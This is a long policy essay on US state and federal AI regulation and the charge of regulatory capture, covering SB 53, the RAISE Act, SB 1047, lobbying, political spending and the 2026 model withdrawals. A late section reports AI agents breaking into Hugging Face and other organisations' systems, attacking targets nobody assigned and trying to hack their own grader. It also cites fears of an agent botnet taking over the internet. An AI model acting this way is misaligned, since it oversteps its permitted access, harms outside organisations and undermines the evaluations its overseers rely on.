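These findings apply best to an AI law that covers thousands of ordinary businesses, as Colorado's 2024 act would have done, and much less to one that covers a handful of companies. The GDPR raised app developers' costs and also cut their income, since more than two-thirds of app revenue came from advertising, which often depends on personal data. A duty to publish a safety plan does not cut a company's income.

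AI customers could still behave much as the websites did. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers may put more trust in the one that the law requires to publish a safety plan. An exempt start-up would then have to write a plan anyway to compete, so the exemption would not save it much.

### Whom California and New York cover

Two of the state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sort developers by computing power and then by revenue.

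SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue of companies under common control counts towards the total, so a start-up owned by Google would meet the revenue threshold even if it sold little itself.

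Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees responsible for safety who report dangers. Only large developers have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to file a report would not be fined under the act.

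New York began with a harsher law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original version defined large developers by computing and let the state seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators then adopted California's revenue test and cut the penalties by 90%. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 March 2026.

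| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in revenue | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
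| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs |

Neither law places much direct burden on a start-up that builds its product on another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's definition excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on models developed by others. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing, so a company that adapts a downloaded open model with a little extra training seems to fall outside too.

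SB 53 also does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. Large developers must describe how they protect *unreleased* model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but they are still free to publish the weights. This removes the most serious objection that supporters of open models had to SB 1047, the state's previous attempt.

### What compliance costs

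Published cost estimates are rough, and the most useful ones concern other rules. Rinehart (2025) collected several in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* before California or New York had passed its law. The closest comparison is the quarterly reporting that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's AI order. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

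The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that this was much too low. An executive at a payments company guessed that the rule could cost a firm between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as the compliance officer, and they gave first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. This check is ingenious but weak as a measurement, because nobody, including the chatbots, had any experience of complying with the rule.

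Even the executive's highest figure is only 0.16 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require more work than Biden's rule would have, particularly writing a safety plan, but the annual cost would have to reach $5 million to equal 1 per cent of such a company's revenue. Many of the companies concerned had already written such plans voluntarily.

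Rinehart's other example gives much stronger support to the concern about small firms. California's privacy regulations require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data, and as many as 52,326 might have to comply. The state's economists assumed that employees would do the work, spending 120 hours in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 for each business. A small business without a compliance officer would need to hire a consultant, and at $148 an hour the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. The small firm would then pay more in dollars as well as a larger share of its revenue.

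The estimates for the EU's AI Act are harder to use because they are upper limits and have different implications for competition. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. A percentage would be a small sum for a cheap system, while a charge of €400,000 would be the same whatever the company's size.

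### SB 1047 as a test

Companies' responses to SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, offer a way to test the charge. If safety rules are meant to shut out small competitors, the biggest developers should have supported the bill and start-ups should have opposed it.

The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sought penalties based on the cost of the computing used in training. The bill was much more demanding than SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

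More than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that the vague language of California's AI safety bill could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Several open-source groups and prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also opposed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported.

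But the incumbents also opposed the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. A legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, Meta as having concerns and IBM as fully opposed. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to trade groups that lobbied against it, although members do not necessarily share all of their trade group's positions. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty.

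Musk's xAI, the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and campaign groups such as Encode were on the other side. Anthropic was somewhere in between. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

The changes Anthropic requested fit poorly with the theory that it wanted to capture a regulator. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have been the new regulator. They did so. Anthropic also asked them to drop a requirement that large cloud companies identify their customers, and to limit penalties mostly to cases where a company had caused harm or created an imminent danger.

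Sacks could have quoted the passage in Anthropic's letter where the company said the bill would be a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and would force other developers to adopt safety plans when some still had none. As with SB 53, this would have raised rivals' costs, but those rivals were other large developers. Anthropic wrote approvingly that the bill largely exempted smaller players.

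Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case that California's SB 1047 would burden start-ups, which it put to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 2 August. The firm said some young AI companies already spent more than $100 million on training, the bill's threshold for covering a model. Anyone who modified a covered model might also come under the law whatever the modification cost, which it said would hurt companies that build on open models. Developers would have to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and the firm argued that start-ups would need expensive outside lawyers for this, while large companies already had "armies of lawyers". It also objected that the new division created by the bill could change the definition of a covered model from 2027.

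The firm was right that a fixed computing threshold might come to cover smaller companies. It noted that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and cited 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that were weaker than a modern phone. The threshold in Biden's order had the same weakness, which is a good reason to add a revenue test, as California did in its next law.

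The same letter undermines the claim about motive. It says that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech", but also that nearly every major developer and investor in AI had objected to it. Large companies may have misjudged their own interests, but that seems unlikely in Google's case. The interests of start-up investors and incumbents also partly overlapped, because Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, as Transformer points out.

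Supporters of the bill thought this settled the argument. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten wrote that three of the biggest AI companies had proved the capture theory "exactly wrong" by opposing the bill, and complained that no opponent had admitted it. I think this goes slightly too far. The companies' opposition is good evidence that they weren't behind the bill, but it doesn't show whether the bill would have hurt start-ups, because a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule costs its competitors more. OpenAI's position is also compatible with Altman's wish for a federal licence a year earlier, since a company can want a single federal regulator without wanting a state one.

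Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, a focus that was meant to protect small companies. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

### The milder laws of 2025

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, requires less than his first. It has no shutdown requirement and no duties for cloud companies. An earlier draft required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final act instead requires large developers only to explain how they use outside assessors.

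Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI and Meta did not, though both were fairly relaxed about the result. Start-up investors who had fought SB 1047 over its cost to small firms had less to object to in this one, and shifted their argument towards the patchwork of state laws.

In New York, a leading investor in start-ups and an executive at a leading incumbent helped fund a campaign against the same legislator. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, who was running for Congress. When Hochul signed the act the following month, OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of it, while saying that they wanted a federal law.

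The simplest explanation for all these positions is that large AI companies accept rules that cost them little and resist those that cost them a lot. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field", and a law that requires what the leading firms already do will cost them little.

People who believe the capture charge can reasonably be suspicious of a safety rule if it defines a responsible developer by what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were doing in 2025. A newcomer with a better idea may have to follow their approach instead. SB 53 lessens this problem by letting each developer largely decide what goes in its safety plan, including how to test for dangerous capabilities and what to do about them. It then requires the developer to follow that plan.

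### Licences and prior approval

The charge of regulatory capture is much harder to dismiss when a rule makes companies wait for government permission. Altman proposed a licensing rule of this kind in 2023, and in 2026 some of Trump's populist allies wanted to require government approval for powerful models.

If approval takes six months, the invented company with $10 billion in revenue can keep selling its existing model. The start-up, which spends $20 million a year and has nothing else to sell, spends $10 million while it waits, five times the annual cost of the paperwork. Its investors may not wait that long. Officials will also need a standard for a safe model, and the people who know most about the subject work for the incumbents. Even without corruption, the tests could end up suited to the models that those companies know how to build.

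Open models would be particularly hard to approve if an agency required developers to monitor their users, or to withdraw a model if something went wrong, because anyone can download an open model.

Neither California nor New York has gone as far as licensing, but New York has taken a small step in that direction. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus anything else the regulator requires, but the developer does not have to pass a safety test to file it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can write rules directly, while California's law relies on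 recommendations to the legislature. The New York regulator's powers therefore give more reason to worry about gradual licensing than anything in SB 53.

The best reply is that if a licence applied only to frontier models, the price of computing would keep out far more competitors than the licence did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a training run cost $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, roughly 800 times as much as for GPT-2. Every applicant would therefore already have raised enormous sums. Legislators could shorten the wait for a licence by setting a deadline after which a model counts as approved, and they could pay for the testing so that newcomers would not have to.

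If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous coming from a company with twenty employees as from a large one. Governments require small drug companies to run safety trials, even though trials favour large companies. On this view, protection requires some loss of competition, and whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the danger is.

That reply gives up the exemption that makes SB 53 so easy to defend. If the licensing threshold rises with the frontier, developers will be able to reach last year's dangerous capabilities without a licence, while a fixed threshold would cover those developers but also more and more of the small firms that Andreessen Horowitz was worried about. I don't see a threshold that avoids both problems, unless defences against the older models improve quickly enough.

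In SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They added that those companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

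## Has the administration's own AI policy favoured particular companies?

When the White House published its March 2026 framework for overriding state AI laws, Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called it "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said it delivered "Big Tech's top policy priority", Common Dreams reported. Both were turning the charge of regulatory capture against the administration's own policy, as Hawley had done over the effort to block state laws in 2025.

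Capture through deregulation is harder to prove. As with the moratorium, removing a rule usually helps the whole industry, including start-ups, so the industry's approval doesn't show that officials meant to favour any particular firm. The best evidence would be a decision that one company wanted and its rivals didn't, and that officials had no good public reason to make. Few of the administration's decisions clearly meet all three conditions.

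### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House science office invited suggestions for the AI Action Plan. The companies replied by the middle of March.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that AI companies voluntarily share their models and their knowledge of the risks with the federal government in return for relief from the 781 AI bills that it said state legislators had introduced that year. The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" for companies, perhaps by "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies that took part would be exempt from state laws on frontier model security such as SB 1047, though OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this would need an act of Congress. It also wanted the government to protect training models on copyrighted works as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

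One of OpenAI's smaller requests fits the textbook idea of capture better than its large ones. The company wanted a faster route through the security review that cloud software must pass before federal agencies can use it. One of the criteria it suggested was that the supplier have its own AI model, ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. If officials applied that strictly, a start-up selling a tool built on another company's model would have to go through the slower review.

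In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also sought preemption of state laws on frontier models and access to copyrighted material for training, and complained about "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" in government software. Google named no company, but it competes with Microsoft for that business, so this looks like one incumbent asking Washington for help against another. It also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", a line quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

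Meta spent most of its submission defending open models, which it was then giving away. It asked the government not to put export controls on them and wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models wherever they could. Platformer searched the submissions for the word "safety" and found it once in OpenAI's, once in Google's and not at all in Meta's.

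Andreessen Horowitz argued on behalf of start-ups, or "Little Tech". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that the federal government should lead on AI models while states punish harmful conduct within their borders. They wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development, because some start-ups "have no lawyer on staff at all". They also asked for a public institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power and data. They claimed that every recent cutting-edge AI product had come from a start-up rather than a Big Tech incumbent, which is plausible only if OpenAI, one of the firm's own investments, counts as a start-up.

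### What the administration did

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules in place of state laws on AI models | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Trump backed preemption; Congress has not passed it |
| A voluntary federal "front door" for AI companies | OpenAI | The renamed AI Safety Institute took on much of this role in June 2025 |
| Protection for training on copyrighted works | All four | Not in the Action Plan; Trump supported the idea in his speech |
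| Support for open models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | In the Action Plan |
| Biden's chip export rule | OpenAI wanted to keep its structure; Google objected to its burdens | The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025 |
| Faster approval for data centres and power | OpenAI, Google | In the Action Plan, with an executive order the same day |

OpenAI's request for a front door to the government is the closest match between a company's proposals and the administration's policy. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department said it would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. OpenAI also asked officials to check foreign models for back doors, as the Action Plan then recommended. But under Biden the institute was already testing models through voluntary agreements, and Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to evaluate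 models quickly. Officials may have followed OpenAI's advice, or they may have kept a useful programme and dropped a name they disliked.

The copyright request is the best evidence against the idea that the companies wrote the plan. All four made it, and it mattered greatly to them because authors and publishers were suing AI developers over this issue. The law firm Skadden (2025) noted that the plan did not address it, though Trump endorsed the principle in his launch speech. Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* praised him for defending the right to "read and learn", which the group thinks should cover AI training, but regretted that the plan offered no way to protect it.

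On preemption, the companies could have influenced the administration, or the administration could have influenced the companies. Vance had given his Paris speech and Trump had signed Order 14179 before any of the companies sent in their proposals. OpenAI opened its letter by quoting the order, and Google borrowed Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle". Companies write such letters to sound like the officials who will read them. Think tanks and civil society groups also sent in proposals, and Just Security found that the submissions converged on energy, preemption and export controls. Any Republican administration would probably have included these subjects in its plan.

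The match on liability is more specific. In the March 2026 framework, the White House said states should not penalise AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", which is very nearly what Google had requested a year earlier. But this is a common free-market view that Andreessen Horowitz shares, so the match doesn't show that the framework favoured Google in particular.

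### Chips and open models

The companies disagreed about export controls, so any decision by the administration would go against what some of them wanted. A rule issued in Biden's last week in office sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the top one. Google said the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, attacked the rule outright, and the Commerce Department dropped it.

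In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government got 25 per cent of the proceeds. This comes closer than anything else to a favour for a particular company, since it concerned one firm's product and many Republican security hawks opposed it. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's main argument against AI rules, which is that America must not let China catch up. Sacks defended such sales by arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, and help it grow. Nvidia stands to gain from the sales, but that doesn't settle the strategic question of whether Sacks is right.

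Other policies work against incumbents, including the administration's support for open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic charge for access to models that they keep closed, and a good free model limits what they can charge. An administration that existed to serve the leading developers would be unlikely to promote free alternatives to their products. Skadden read the plan as a "strong signal" in favour of open models and advised developers to consider it when deciding whether to release their own.

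But Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, also asked for this policy. Nvidia gains too, because running open models requires chips. Support for open models therefore helps some incumbents against others, as well as small firms. This support still counts against the capture theory in Stigler's sense, because it makes the market easier to enter.

The Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's search engine is also mixed evidence of favouritism. Under Trump the department kept Biden's demand that Google sell its Chrome browser, which a judge refused in September 2025. It dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

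### Sacks's investments

Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest unless they receive a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had already sold more than $200 million in digital assets and related investments, of which at least $85 million was his.

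On 30 November 2025 The New York Times published an investigation of the investments David Sacks had kept. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. His filings listed 438 of the investments as software or hardware, although the companies advertised themselves as AI businesses. The newspaper also reported that he had given Silicon Valley friends unusual access to the White House and had helped open foreign markets to Nvidia.

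Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and published a letter in which his lawyers accused the newspaper of ignoring the facts he had given it. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that the job had cost him money. A White House spokeswoman called him an invaluable asset to Trump's agenda.

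The investigation showed that Sacks stood to gain from a lightly regulated AI industry. It did not show that he had changed any policy to help a company he owned part of, and his views on regulation were common among venture capitalists and long predated his time in office. That defence is reasonable, but Sacks did not extend it to Anthropic. He treated the company's commercial interest as proof that its warnings were a strategy. By the same reasoning, his 449 investments would prove that his warnings about regulation were a strategy too.

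### Money for candidates

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Both used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million pledged. Its position on regulation is in line with Sacks's, according to Fortune (2025), and it wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker updated in late November 2026, puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave $50 million of that, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, which together make up 93 per cent of the total.

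The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. It spent nothing opposing Republicans, although Republicans had done much to defeat preemption in 2025.

Public First, the rival network, favours tighter regulation. It spent more than $63 million by its own count, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report. Citation Needed's tracker lists only $37.3 million for Leading the Future, probably because it counts only direct spending for or against named candidates. On either figure, the side that Sacks described as a wealthy machine for frightening people spent about as much as the side that agreed with him, or more.

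Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to elect anyone. The restriction on the first gift, reported in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, surprised people who had expected the money to pay for campaign advertisements.

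The restriction matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, other donors' money is free for elections. By the end of September, the group had passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First* (all 2026). That money must have come from other donors, whom this kind of non-profit does not have to name. People at Anthropic also gave directly to the Public First super PAC, contributing about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million it had raised, including $1 million from Amodei.

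*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that the two networks put $21.3 million into the Bores primary alone. Bores lost, and both networks then became more cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge reported that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in it. Watchdogs thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many held safe seats. It also spent millions on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in one of the biggest upsets of the year. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law.

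Brockman, one of the biggest donors, paid for a campaign against strict AI rules even as OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety legislation. OpenAI said the gift was personal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Reuters also cites a New York Times report that the Brockmans backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. A spokesman for Leading the Future said it wanted a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

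Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted that OpenAI had also asked California to toughen a law it once fought. She argued that the positions are consistent if the company's real concern is "who holds the pen". Google has since gone further. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests a regulatory organisation for frontier AI, modelled on the self-governing bodies that state supreme courts oversee for lawyers, and no new regulatory regimes for less capable models. The exemption would spare most start-ups, but whoever ran the new body would set the conditions for entering the top of the market. Stigler studied occupational licensing because of this kind of control over entry.

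### Money for Trump, and lobbying

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies and executives began by giving to Trump's incoming administration in late 2024, got "returns" in the form of influence over policy, and then turned to Congress. It counts more than $180 million in gifts to super PACs and groups that hide their donors ahead of the 2026 elections. Money for members of Congress is weak evidence of whether the White House favoured anyone, so the group's argument about the earlier gifts to the administration is more directly relevant.

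Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, his largest political gift up to then. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, gave $5 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC, its only disclosed federal contribution, according to the Brennan Center. Altman also gave the legal maximum, a few thousand dollars, to several Republicans in Congress, including Thom Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium. Given its size, the gift to Tillis is more a sign of friendship than an attempt to buy influence.

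The gifts to Trump are large enough to raise the question of whether they bought policy, and five months later OpenAI got the "front door" to the federal government that it had sought. But it did not get the copyright declaration or the version of the chip rule it wanted, and in June 2026 it had to hold back a product at the government's request. Those setbacks make it less likely that the gifts bought policy.

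Federal lobbying is a smaller and older expense. Meta reported spending more than $24 million on it in 2024, across all the issues that concern the company, which is more than three times Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. Companies must report how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not what they asked for, so these totals show little beyond which companies can afford to lobby heavily.

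### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. He stated in the order that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. In the same period OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

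Export controls let the department forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners, or require it to get a licence first. Congress wrote these powers for weapons and sensitive equipment, and exempted most decisions under them from the usual court review. Officials can therefore act within hours and owe outsiders very little explanation. For a company that sells one online service worldwide, such an order can effectively take the product off the market.

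Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the free-market group that had praised Vance's Paris speech, saw a "vibe shift" in the administration, whose first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) reprints his comments to Politico, in which he warned against making "politically unfavored actors" pull their models from the market late on a Friday. He also said that the vetting of new models was clearly "not voluntary at all". Others told Politico that the government would in effect require licences, despite what Trump had written in the order.

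By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in Lawfare, was describing the arrangement as de facto licensing. A company may legally release a model without showing it to officials, but it will show them because it has seen what they can do to a model they object to. An informal licence is also more open to favouritism than the one Altman proposed in 2023. A licensing law would at least state what an applicant has to prove and how long the agency may take, and a rejected company could appeal. Under the informal system, a developer's best protection is to be on good terms with the White House. Large companies with Washington offices can manage this more easily than small ones, though for now only a handful of large companies build models capable enough to attract officials' attention.

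*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico the administration's improvised oversight was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, and that they now wanted formal rules. Biden's order had at least let developers decide whether to release their models.

There are grounds to suspect that the administration punished Anthropic for its politics. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw models that were already on sale, whereas OpenAI, whose chief executive had donated to Trump's inauguration, held back part of a launch by agreement. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and Judge Lin later found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company.

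The administration's security case is nevertheless serious, and Anthropic supplied some of the best evidence for it. The company says that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic judged that model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders. Officials had reason to fear that hostile governments would use its successors to break into hospitals or power grids, a threat they had written about in the Action Plan a year before. They also had reason to act quickly, because an attacker needs only a short time with such a model to find flaws that defenders will spend months repairing. And they did restrain OpenAI, which is hard to explain if the whole purpose was to hurt Anthropic.

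Three weeks after getting its models back, Anthropic called for governments to have a stronger power than the one that had just hurt it. In its July statement announcing a second gift to Public First Action, the company said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to check developers' safety claims, fine them, and "ultimately have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That goes well beyond SB 53, and Sacks could fairly cite it as a request for a barrier that newcomers would one day face. But it is an odd request from a company seeking favours, since it would give more power to a government that had just used its power against Anthropic.

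If officials were acting on security concerns rather than favouritism, they would have applied the same tests to both companies' models and could say what Anthropic changed between 12 June and 1 July. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it treated the two companies alike.

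## How did the administration respond when AI executives asked for a slowdown?

In July 2026 Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies said he was right. Vance had warned in Paris about incumbents asking for safety regulation, and they were now doing so in public. Vance, Sacks and Trump all declined to support them, but gave contradictory reasons.

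### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. In posts on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He wanted the laboratories to coordinate, and thought that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026).

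People took the warning seriously partly because of two disclosures that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three other organisations after a configuration error gave the models internet access.

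In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

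Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from the weak models of the time. He argued that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take the time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop.

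### What each of them wanted from government

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, some of which would need legal support from the government. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side could verify, while keeping advanced chips from China. Because laws take time, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards together without waiting for them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

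Altman agreed that weekend and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He wrote that the help his company needed from government was "for international coordination". Musk replied, "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* did not count this as an endorsement of the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

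The executives differed in what they wanted from the government. Amodei wanted binding rules for his competitors. In their replies to him, Altman asked for diplomacy and Musk asked the government for nothing. Officials mostly responded as if all of them had asked for regulation.

### A Trojan horse, a hoax and Frankenstein

Vance was the first to speak to reporters. He acknowledged that AI had risks, but he found it "a little bit weird" that so many leading companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He named no company and didn't explain what he thought the requests concealed, the news agency IANS noted on 14 September. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on smart rules that would keep the United States ahead of China.

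Trump was much blunter the same day. He wrote that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was "a HOAX", that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

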